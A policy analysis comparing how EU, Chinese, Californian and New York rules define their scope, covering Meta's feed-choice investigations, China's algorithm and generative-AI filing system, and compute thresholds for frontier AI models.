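Coimisiún na Meán announced the investigations on 5 May in *Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram* (2026). The regulator is examining whether users can easily select and change their preferred feed, under Article 27(3), and whether the interfaces manipulate them out of choosing the unprofiled one, under Article 25(1). The investigations do not cover Article 38, probably because the Act makes the Commission the only regulator that can enforce it. Two authorities therefore have to deal with what users would see as a single problem with a button. Meta denies any breach.

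Meta has also contested the Irish investigations, although the Act makes the Irish regulator responsible for overseeing it. Echo Live's *Facebook parent firm Meta launches legal challenge to Coimisiún na Meán investigations* reported that the High Court in Dublin had given Meta permission to seek an order halting both investigations. In November 2026, the same court rejected a challenge by Elon Musk and X Holdings to a separate investigation of X. Irish Legal News' *High Court* reported that the court allowed the regulator to proceed and held that Musk and X Holdings could raise the same objections at the end if the outcome went against them. The Irish Times' *High Court rejects Elon Musk’s ‘lead’ challenge to Coimisiún na Meán investigation* (2026) quoted the judge's description of the decision as a "form of lead judgment" for other cases. The decision is a bad sign for Meta if its challenge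 rests on similar grounds, but no ruling on Meta's challenge has been reported.

### What a chronological feed costs a platform

Bits of Freedom attributed Meta's design to advertising revenue, which depends on how long people stay. The best evidence on how much a chronological feed reduces that time comes from Meta's own platforms. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to randomly assign consenting US users to the usual algorithmic feed or a chronological one for three months around the 2020 election.

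The participants were heavier users than most. Those who kept the algorithmic feed spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. The chronological feed therefore cut time on Facebook by about 21% (1.37/1.73 = 0.79). For Instagram, the figures were 107% and 84%, a cut of about 11%.

The later experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues gives weaker evidence of an effect in the same direction. It measured engagement rather than minutes, so the sizes of the two effects are not directly comparable. Both experiments are several years old, and recommender systems have changed since.

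The Facebook result explains why the default and the resets matter commercially. If 5% of users chose a lasting chronological feed and each spent 21% less time on the app, total time would fall by about 1%. If the chronological feed became everyone's default and nobody switched back, it would fall by 21%. The rule in Article 38 is cheap for a platform as long as few people use the option, which gives the platform a reason to keep it that way. (People who choose the chronological feed for themselves may react differently from people assigned to it, so the 1% is only a guide.)

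The 2020 experiment gives less support to another of Bits of Freedom's arguments, that profiled feeds increase political polarisation. Guess and colleagues found no significant change in polarisation or political knowledge after three months with a chronological feed. This doesn't rule out slower effects, or effects that appear only when a whole country's feeds change. But the case for Article 38 is stronger if it rests on people's freedom to choose how they get information, which is the basis the Dutch court relied on.

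### The Commission and the default feed

In 2026, the Commission began to challenge profiled feeds. It relied on the duty of very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Because that duty covers the whole service, a platform can't satisfy it just by adding an unprofiled alternative that users may ignore.

The Commission's first target was TikTok. In preliminary findings on 6 February, it concluded that features such as infinite scroll could push people into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). *EU Commission finds platforms addictive design breaches DSA*, by the law firm Matheson, lists the suggested remedies, which include effective screen-time breaks, particularly at night, and changes to the recommender system. TikTok called the findings "categorically false".

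Similar findings against Meta followed on 10 July. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and "highly personalised recommender systems" as the features under investigation. The list resembles the one in Florida's HB 3, but a platform can't avoid the European law by dropping every listed feature. Facebook and Instagram are covered because of their size, and the Commission can add another feature if Meta replaces one of these with something equally compelling. As a result, a platform can't tell from the statute exactly what it has to change.

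The Commission went further on 6 November, when it accused TikTok of leading people into "rabbit holes" of videos about subjects such as weight loss and mental health. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials called this the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender system. Officials want TikTok to give more weight to preferences that users state explicitly and to stop using viewing time to recommend videos (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*).

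The invented scores for Ana's five videos show how this differs from Article 38. Her app gave a weight of 2 to the chance that she would finish a video. If that weight falls to zero and the other two stay the same, her cousin's birthday moves to the top with 0.30 and the climbing video drops to second with 0.25. The prank video falls from second to last with 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.20, because the chance that she would finish it no longer counts, while the chance that she would report it still does. The feed still uses profiling, and Ana gets the new order without having to find a setting.

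Such a rule would also be hard to define. A platform barred from using viewing time could instead predict whether Ana will open another video afterwards, or how soon she will return to the app, and produce much the same ranking. The Commission would have to decide whether the rule covers these substitutes too.

None of the findings is final, and none has led to a decision or fine yet. TikTok disputes the November findings as "fundamentally inaccurate" and can respond before the Commission decides. Meta settled a different matter after the threat of a fine by promising to let users report illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to Kitson (2026), in *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*. The Commission has not set a comparable limit on the number of clicks needed to reach a feed without profiling.

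## Registering algorithms: China's filing system and off switch

In August 2022, China's internet regulator published short descriptions of thirty algorithms from companies including Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. In *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, Sheehan and Du (2022) compared those entries with the user manual for the filing website. They concluded that companies were giving the government much more information than the public could see, though apparently not their code.

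China's 2022 provisions on algorithmic recommendation require a service to file details of its algorithms if the service could influence public opinion or get people to act together. The provisions set no numerical threshold for either. They also require a way to turn personalisation off. That duty took effect in March 2022, more than a year before Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act applied to Facebook and Instagram.

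### From launch to filing number

The provisions cover any service that uses one of five kinds of algorithm to provide information, but only those with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities" have to file. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), an English translation, sets out the procedure in Articles 24 to 26:

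1. Within 10 working days of starting the service, the provider submits its name, the form of the service, its field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to publish.
2. The regulator has 30 working days to respond. If the materials are complete, it grants the filing, issues a number and publishes the entry. If they are incomplete, it refuses and explains why.
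3. The provider displays the number in a clear position on its website or app, with a link to the published entry.
4. The provider updates the filing within 10 working days of any change, and cancels it within 20 working days of closing the service.

A new app could therefore run for 40 working days, or about eight weeks, before the public sees an entry. Under the written rules, firms notify the regulator after launch, and its decision depends only on whether the filing is complete.

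Article 27 adds a security assessment for the same services, under "relevant State regulations". The rules on such assessments, translated in DigiChina's *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* (2018), require the provider of a new service to send its report to the local internet regulator and the police before launch, whereas the algorithm filing comes after launch. The report covers matters such as verifying users' identities, keeping logs and preventing "the risk of losing control over social mobilization".

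The public entry that Sheehan and Du describe is usually a single page with six short answers. The manual's screenshots show that the provider must also name each dataset used to train the model, give its source, and state whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information. The provider also uploads the self-assessment as a PDF. The manual did not explain what the self-assessment had to contain, so it could be anything from thorough to perfunctory.

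More disclosure helps only if officials understand it. Sheehan and Du cite a report that ByteDance employees at one meeting had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to the regulator.

On 9 November 2026, a single filing system for algorithms, generative AI, deep synthesis (AI-made or AI-altered media) and blockchain services replaced the original algorithm filing website. The Cyberspace Administration of China announced the new system in a notice, *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026).

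### A trigger without a number

The 2022 provisions don't define "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", but the 2018 rules define them for security assessments. The definition includes discussion forums, blogs, group chats, live-streaming, short-video services and mini-apps (small programs that run inside a larger app). A second clause adds any other service that gives people a channel for expressing public opinion or has "the capacity to incite the public to engage in specific activities". The research group China Media Project read the rules as covering every service that might influence the news or support collective action.

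Suppose a small company runs an app that recommends its own recipes. The app uses a recommendation algorithm, but the company can argue that it has no duty to file. Once the app lets users post short videos, the company offers a service on the list, however many users it has. Arguing about how to count those users, as Zalando did in Europe, would not help it.

Size matters in other parts of the system. A provider must complete a new security assessment when a marked rise in users changes its service's influence, and Article 23 requires regulators to grade providers partly by their number of users. A local internet office or police body can also require an assessment by written notice, even if the company believes its service has no effect on public opinion.

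The filing system has taken in services that are not obvious channels for public opinion. Sheehan and Du mention filings for software that detects illegal content, and others that concern the treatment of food-delivery workers. China's later rules on generative AI use the same trigger, and in July 2026 Sina reposted an official notice of filings for seven AI services that run on phones, including Apple Intelligence (*关于发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告*, 2026). Because the trigger's wording sets no clear limit, either the regulator interprets it very broadly or companies file to be safe.

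### What Weibo's entry reveals

Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to X, publishes a "hot search" list of topics that are attracting attention. Its entry, as quoted by Sheehan and Du, describes an algorithm that adds "search popularity, discussion popularity, and dissemination popularity" and multiplies the total by an "interaction rate coefficient". As a formula:

heat = (search + discussion + dissemination) × interaction rate

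Suppose a film star's divorce scores 60 for search, 30 for discussion and 10 for dissemination, with an interaction rate of 0.9. Its heat is 100 × 0.9 = 90. A flood scores 80, 30 and 10, with a rate of 0.7, so its heat is 120 × 0.7 = 84. The divorce ranks first although more people searched for the flood. (All these figures are invented.)

According to the entry, the list ranks items by more than search counts, and interaction can change the order. The formula does not depend on who is viewing the list, so it describes a popularity chart, which California's definition of an addictive feed would not cover.

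But a reader could not reproduce the list from the formula, which omits how Weibo measures each kind of popularity, the period it measures over, and how it calculates the interaction rate. Sheehan and Du say that someone who knew nothing about this particular algorithm could more or less have guessed the description.

The formula also leaves out human intervention. Article 11 of the provisions requires providers to have a mechanism for such intervention and to promote material that fits "mainstream value orientations" in prominent places, expressly including hot searches. Article 14 forbids them from controlling hot searches to influence public opinion. If a topic vanishes from Weibo's list, a reader can't tell from the formula whether people lost interest or an employee removed it.

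### Article 17 and the off switch

Article 17 applies to every provider the provisions cover, including those that don't have to file. Providers must offer users either "a choice to not target their individual characteristics" or "a convenient option to switch off algorithmic recommendation services". If users switch the services off, the provider must "immediately cease providing related services".

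Under a literal reading, switching off algorithmic recommendation would also disable ranking and search filters, since both are among the five kinds of algorithm. Few apps would be usable without them, so a provider has good reason to offer an option without personal targeting instead and show popular items. Article 17 applies the word "convenient" only to the switch, so a provider that chooses the untargeted option could argue that the article does not limit how many menus a user must open to find it. A regulator might well reject so narrow a reading.

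The article is also vague about how long the choice lasts. An app that resumed personalisation the next time the user opened it would hardly have "ceased" it, so the resets that the Dutch court found in Meta's apps would be hard to defend. A setting that expired after six months would be harder to judge.

There is no good recent evidence on how many taps it takes to reach the setting in the largest Chinese apps or whether it stays in place. A useful test would count the taps from the feed, then check the setting after closing the app, installing an update, logging in on another phone and waiting several months. Without such a test, outsiders can't distinguish an app with a lasting switch from one with a hidden switch that keeps resetting.

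Article 17 also requires providers to let users choose or delete the tags that the algorithm uses to describe them. If Ana used her app in China and it had tagged her as interested in dieting, she could delete that tag and keep the one for climbing. California's exceptions, by contrast, don't clearly let a platform act on a teenager's request about a subject. The Chinese right depends on the system storing interests as labels. A system like X's, which converts a user's history into lists of numbers, may have no "dieting" tag to delete. Even if it does, it may infer the interest again from the next dieting video Ana finishes.

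### Generic entries, hired agents and official campaigns

Weibo's description is a good example of minimal compliance, since it answers the question but tells the public very little. The regulator shares responsibility. Providers propose the text of their entries, but the form asked only for short answers, and officials published these entries.

Some companies pay others to prepare the documents. In *森辰智算* (2026), an advertisement, a filing agent offers to write both the application and the algorithm's security self-assessment. Hiring an expert is not improper, but the regulator may learn less about the algorithm from an assessment written mainly to get through the process than from one written by the engineers who run it.

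Late and missing filings are much harder to study. The registry lists only the services that filed, and because the filing requirement has no numerical threshold, an outsider can't reliably list those that should have. In Europe, anyone can compare a platform's published user count with the threshold of 45 million. The public record also contains little about penalties for failing to file, so it doesn't show whether most companies comply or whether officials settle problems privately.

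A provider that fails to file, display its filing number or provide the off switch ordinarily gets a warning and an order to fix the problem. If it refuses, or if the case is serious, the authorities can fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (at most about $14,000), unless another law sets a different penalty. They must also order it to suspend updates temporarily. The fine would be negligible for a large platform, but a news or video app that could not add new content would soon lose its audience.

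Regulators have also run campaigns aimed at what algorithms do. In November 2024, the Cyberspace Administration and three other agencies began one against problems such as feeds that confine users to narrow interests, manipulated trending lists, price discrimination and the treatment of delivery workers. The Administration has since applied a "negative list" to the algorithms of food-delivery and other everyday service platforms. It reported initial results on 8 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China published results from implementing negative list of algorithms*. The 2022 provisions already covered several of these problems, so the campaigns suggest that rules and filings had not been enough to change the platforms' behaviour.

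### A second filing for generative AI

The registry was easy to extend. China created it through its rules on recommendation algorithms and soon amended it through rules on deep synthesis, according to a later study by Sheehan. In 2023, interim measures on generative AI applied the same filing trigger to services such as chatbots and image generators, and directed their providers to the 2022 filing procedure.

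The text suggested that AI companies would only have to file as feed companies did. In practice, the regulator created a second and much harder procedure. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, draws on official documents, Chinese legal commentary and interviews with lawyers who had guided companies through the procedure between April and June 2024. The lawyers called the result a "dual registration system".

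A company usually begins with the ordinary algorithm filing, which Bit Wise describes as largely a formality. A public-facing product then needs a separate model filing, for which the company submits a security self-assessment, its service agreement, its rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions, and gives the provincial regulator test accounts. Officials, or outside bodies working for them, test the model before launch, and the company may have to retrain and resubmit it several times until they are satisfied. Everyone Bit Wise spoke to expected the tests to focus on content control.

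Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who reports that many AI firms now need only register their security assessments with local offices. Sheehan argues that regulators turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with the model. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan on public-facing models, because a company that must wait for approval before launch effectively needs a licence. Zhang's description better fits the lighter procedure now available for services built on another company's model, so the two scholars may partly be describing different products.

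The algorithm filing and the model filing produce very different totals. Gradient Flow's *Inside China's AI Registry*, which uses data collected for Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, counts 3,739 generative AI tools from about 2,353 companies in April 2025, with 250 to 300 more each month. By the end of 2025, only 748 services had completed the model filing. The figures don't measure quite the same thing, because one model can have several algorithm filings. Baidu, for example, filed its ERNIE model once for the public app and once for business customers. Comparable totals for recommendation algorithms are harder to find.

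The totals also don't show how many applicants struggled, because the government publishes only successful filings. A lawyer told Bit Wise that it isn't really possible to fail, since a company can always adjust its model and try again. The news outlet 36kr estimated in May 2024 that 137 of China's 305 models, or about 45%, had completed the filing. Sixty of the 305 belonged to academic institutions that may never have meant to release them. If none of those sixty had filed, the rate for the rest would be 137 out of 245, or 56%.

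### Building on another company's model

A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model doesn't have to repeat the national filing. If the app calls the model directly, for example through an API (which lets one program use another), the company registers with its local internet office instead. A small firm selling a homework helper built on its own model would need to go through the national procedure and probably several rounds of testing. If it used a larger company's filed model, it would register locally and display the model's name and its filing or registration number.

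The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) gives the latest count and the additions for September and October. The earlier figures come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* and Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The totals for 2024 and August 2026 are calculated by subtraction.

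| Date | National model filings | Local registrations |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

National filings rose by 497 in the first ten months of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025. Local registrations grew faster, more than doubling. In September and October, local offices registered 224 apps or functions, while the national office accepted 133 filings.

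This division of labour makes sense if most of the risk lies in the model, since testing the same model for every app would waste officials' time. But an app's builder can change a model's behaviour by giving it new instructions or connecting it to other documents, so a model that passed its tests as a general chatbot might act differently as a companion for lonely teenagers. The local office has to catch such changes, though Bit Wise's sources disagreed about whether provincial offices tested models themselves or only forwarded documents.

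The requirement that the app call the model "directly" is also ambiguous. A firm that only writes instructions for a filed model clearly meets it, but a firm that retrains the model on its own data has arguably made a new model, and the notice does not specify how much retraining is allowed.

The regulator created local registration to let firms avoid the national filing, so choosing it is not circumvention. A firm that registered one model and secretly ran another would be in breach, but users could not tell from the displayed number which model was answering them.

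Bit Wise suggests that some companies could also respond by concentrating on business customers or launching abroad while they wait for approval. Selling only to businesses is not a sure way to avoid needing approval, because officials sometimes treated products meant only for companies as public-facing, according to people in the industry cited in Bit Wise.

### What discretion prevents and what it costs

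A company can't easily avoid the Chinese system by redesigning its service. Removing autoplay or selling more cloud storage doesn't change whether the service could influence public opinion, and if officials disagree with the company about that, they can send a notice. The regulator also added a demanding filing requirement for models without waiting for new wording in the rules.

No firm is known to have circumvented the trigger, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that the trigger is hard to avoid. A firm can only circumvent a rule by falling outside its wording, and it is unclear what this wording covers. A company that wants to stay out can decline to file and hope nobody objects, or persuade officials that its service doesn't count. Either approach would leave little public evidence.

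The drawback is that the filing process is unpredictable. Bit Wise found that the procedure could differ from one company to the next and from one quarter to the next. One lawyer said that with several kinds of security assessment in force at once, "companies will inevitably be confused". Article 25 requires a decision within 30 working days, and reasons if the materials are incomplete, but that offers little protection if officials can withhold acceptance while they ask for another round of changes. A start-up can't plan for a delay of unknown length, whereas a large company with staff who regularly deal with the regulator can probably cope with one.

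Unpublished refusals make unequal treatment hard to detect. If officials approve one chatbot and delay a similar one, the delayed chatbot's maker has no published decisions to compare with its own case. Officials' discretion also has a political purpose. Sheehan and Du argue that the registry reinforces the Communist Party's role as the final judge of what counts as security and risk. A US court would probably reject "social mobilization capabilities" as a trigger in a law affecting speech, since Arkansas lost over "primary purpose", a more precise phrase.

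Broad scope also creates work for the regulator. In August 2024, when the regulator had accepted only 190 model filings, its head, Zhuang Rongwen, was already promising to streamline the process and reduce companies' costs. A lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was struggling to keep up and was considering reserving the full procedure for high-risk models. By October 2026 it had accepted more than six times as many filings as in August 2024, and most new entries were going through the local offices instead.

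## How current laws define a frontier AI model

China's filing rules for AI services depend on whether a service could influence public opinion. Legislators in the European Union, California and New York were more concerned with what a model can do, and they used training compute to identify the models that worried them most. The threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU and ten times that, 10²⁶ FLOP, in the two American states.

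Suppose a company plans to train a language model on 20,000 chips for 90 days. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain a formula for estimating the compute from the hardware:

compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed of one chip × average share of that speed achieved

If each chip can perform 989 trillion operations a second and the company achieves 40% of that, the run takes 20,000 × 7,776,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The model would be well above the European threshold but below the American ones.

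### General-purpose models in the EU

The EU's AI Act regulates models at two levels. The lower level is the general-purpose AI model, which Article 3(63) defines as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into other companies' products. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

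A developer can't tell from the phrase "significant generality" whether its model qualifies, much as Nextdoor couldn't tell what its "primary purpose" was in Arkansas. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model is probably general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. Developers use roughly that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The Commission raised the threshold to this level after a public consultation, because the models in its original examples that fell below 10²³ FLOP came from academic groups and research non-profits.

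Whether a model meets the definition still depends on how general it is. A model that only transcribes speech or only plays chess doesn't meet it, even if training took 10²⁴ FLOP. Models below 10²³ FLOP can still be covered in the exceptional case that they are good at a wide range of tasks. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they don't bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

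Providers of general-purpose models must document them, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. The Act exempts open-source models from the documentation requirement, but only under strict conditions. A model does not qualify if its licence limits it to non-commercial use or requires a separate licence above a certain number of users. It also does not qualify if people can use it only on the provider's own website and the site charges them or shows them advertisements.

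### The presumption of systemic risk

The upper level, the general-purpose model with systemic risk, is the EU's nearest equivalent to a frontier model. Its provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect it against theft and attack. The open-source exemption does not apply at this level.

A model qualifies at this level if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold.

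An AI provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. It might submit benchmark results showing that the model is well behind the leaders. Under the fixed thresholds in the feed laws, a platform with 46 million European users can't escape designation by showing that it is harmless, as Amazon found. The guidelines also bar AI providers from arguing that their safeguards make a model safe, though companies would probably like to. In the Commission's view, a model with safeguards still poses the risks, and the safeguards are part of managing them. The provider must carry out its duties while the Commission considers the case.

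The standard also rises as models improve, because it is a comparison with "the most advanced models". A provider whose model took 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have had a poor argument in 2023, when few models were that large, and has a much better one now. It still has to make the argument, because the compute threshold in Article 51 stays the same until the Commission changes it.

*Article 52* gives a provider two weeks to notify the European Commission after its model meets the condition, or after "it becomes known that it will be met". The company with 20,000 chips would pass 10²⁵ FLOP on about the 15th day of training. But it would know this in advance from its plan, and the guidelines tell providers to make the estimate before the main training run begins, so the Commission should hear about the model before it is fully trained.

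### What a European provider has to count

The guidelines treat everything a provider does to a model after its main training run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle, so renaming an improved version does not reset the compute count. The provider should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The invented figures below illustrate this for a model near the threshold.

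| Work | FLOP | Counts |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 8.0 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic training data, most of it then discarded | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Yes, including the discarded part |
| Fine-tuning | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Safety tests | 0.5 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Experiments that failed but taught the engineers something | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | No |

The total that counts is 1.03 × 10²⁵, so the law presumes systemic risk although the main run alone was 20% below the threshold. The treatment of synthetic data leaves some room for judgement. If the company generates 100 samples and keeps 10, it must count the compute for all 100, but it can leave the compute out as a failed experiment if it abandons the whole attempt. Someone checking the figure would need the company's records to know which happened.

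The provider's estimate only has to be accurate to within 30%, in the provider's best judgement. A provider that honestly reports 0.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP may therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10²⁵. The guidelines require providers below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute use, but they don't cover what a provider should do when the threshold lies inside its margin of error.

Someone who modifies another company's model can become its provider too. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For the 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP model, that is about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, which makes the test about six times stricter in this example. When it published the guidelines, the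 Commission expected few modifications to meet either threshold.

### What has changed in Europe since 2025

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a page on an independent website about the Act, lists 11 changes, none of which alters the tests for general-purpose models. Article 51 still sets the same numerical threshold.

However, the Commission can now enforce the rules. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information and access to models, fine providers up to 3% of global turnover and order them to withdraw a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office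 sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. Its definition of a foundation model, quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), covers models that are trained on broad data, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The operations counted include those used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification by the developer. The statute doesn't mention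 synthetic data, so a Californian developer has to decide whether generating it is part of "training".

Under this definition, the company with 20,000 chips has no duties at first. It would have duties if it later spent another 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP on reinforcement learning, even though neither stage alone would pass 10²⁶ FLOP.

SB 53 then defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to, and a "large frontier developer" as one whose gross revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. It defines an affiliate by control (California Legislature, *California SB 53*, 2025), so if a retail group owns an AI laboratory, the group's sales count towards the laboratory's total, but a minority investor's revenue does not.

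All frontier developers must publish a transparency report on a new model, including its release date, intended uses and restrictions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts this with the EU, where similar disclosures go directly to regulators. Only large frontier developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and report on their assessments of those risks.

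New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now uses nearly the same definitions as California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025, after agreeing changes with legislators, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 (Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The original text defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models (Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*). The amendment replaced the spending threshold with California's revenue threshold of $500 million. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

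New York's amendment changes which developers have the heavier duties. A start-up with $50 million in sales could raise enough from investors to spend $300 million on compute. It would have been a large developer under the original text but is not one under the amended text, however capable its model.

The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, according to a summary by IRMI, an insurance industry publisher. A company that offers a popular chatbot across the United States will almost certainly meet that condition.

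### The definitions side by side

| | EU: general-purpose model | EU: systemic risk | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Model able to do a wide range of tasks | General-purpose model as capable as the most advanced | Foundation model | Foundation model with a link to New York |
| Trigger | Generality, with compute and type of output as a guide | Capability, which the law presumes from compute | Compute, plus revenue for heavier duties | Compute, plus revenue for heavier duties |
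| Number | 10²³ FLOP, in guidelines | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ operations; $500 million | 10²⁶ operations; $500 million |
| Exceptions | Research before release; fewer duties for open-source models | Provider can rebut the presumption | Models for narrow tasks | Models for narrow tasks |
| Who counts | Whoever puts the model on the EU market under its own name, and some modifiers | The same | Whoever trained the model or started to | Whoever trained the model or started to |
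| Duties apply from | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The laws also differ on models that a company keeps to itself, which the row on who counts doesn't show. In California, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training, whether or not it ever releases the model. In the EU, a company becomes a provider when it places a model on the market. The Commission's guidelines narrow this gap by treating internal use as placing on the market if it is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. A model used only to help the company's own researchers may still fall outside the EU rules.

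### Federal attempts to replace the state laws

No federal statute has displaced either state act, and no court is known to have blocked one. President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order can't override a state law by itself, which would take an act of Congress or a successful lawsuit.

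In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). A Senate draft that emerged in September would also override state laws, but it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the November midterm elections, but thinks the new Congress might agree on a federal standard.

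### Where the American numbers came from

The figure of 10²⁶ comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's legislature had by then passed SB 1047, which combined the 10²⁶ threshold with a training cost of more than $100 million. The bill also covered versions of such models fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the compute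 threshold but placed much lighter requirements on companies whose models exceed it.

### Regulating the model or the company

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that legislators should define which companies a law covers instead of which models. They suggested a trigger such as spending $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

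Ball and Ramakrishnan base their case partly on the weakness of compute as a proxy. Developers increasingly improve models by letting them compute for longer while answering, which adds nothing to training compute. They also argue that many of the risks come from how a company behaves. It may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or fail to protect its research from theft. Rules about security and internal use apply naturally to a whole organisation, and it would be strange for them to start and stop with each model. A spending threshold would also exempt most start-ups and universities.

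A law that covers only companies with large AI budgets would miss a small company that might build a dangerous model by finding a cheaper method or starting from a model that someone else has released. The law also has to define which spending counts. A carmaker may spend more than $1 billion on self-driving software, which is AI research by any ordinary meaning but has little to do with general-purpose models. To exclude such work, the law would have to define the relevant kind of AI, which again means describing models. Any duty that a company must perform before releasing a particular product also requires such a description, because the law has to identify the product.

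Feed laws offer evidence both for and against defining the target by company. Arkansas exempted YouTube because of Google's other business, which shows how a definition that depends on the company can go wrong. But platforms have found much to dispute in rules about what counts as a feed and how much time users spend there, and a test of company size would avoid those disputes.

SB 53 combines the two approaches. Its revenue test has the weakness of Arkansas's exemption, because it counts all of a company's revenue, whatever the source. But a company must first have trained a frontier model, so a supermarket chain can't be covered merely for being big. The price of requiring both is that the heavier duties miss a company that fails either test:

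| | Revenue up to $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Has trained a model above 10²⁶ | Transparency reports and other basic duties | All duties |
| Has not | No duties | No duties |

The most worrying box is the top-left one, which would contain a well-funded laboratory that has built one of the most capable models in the world but hasn't started selling it. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would probably cover that laboratory. It would also cover a company in the bottom-right box that spends heavily on AI but has no single training run above 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 leaves that company out altogether.

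### For and against compute as a trigger

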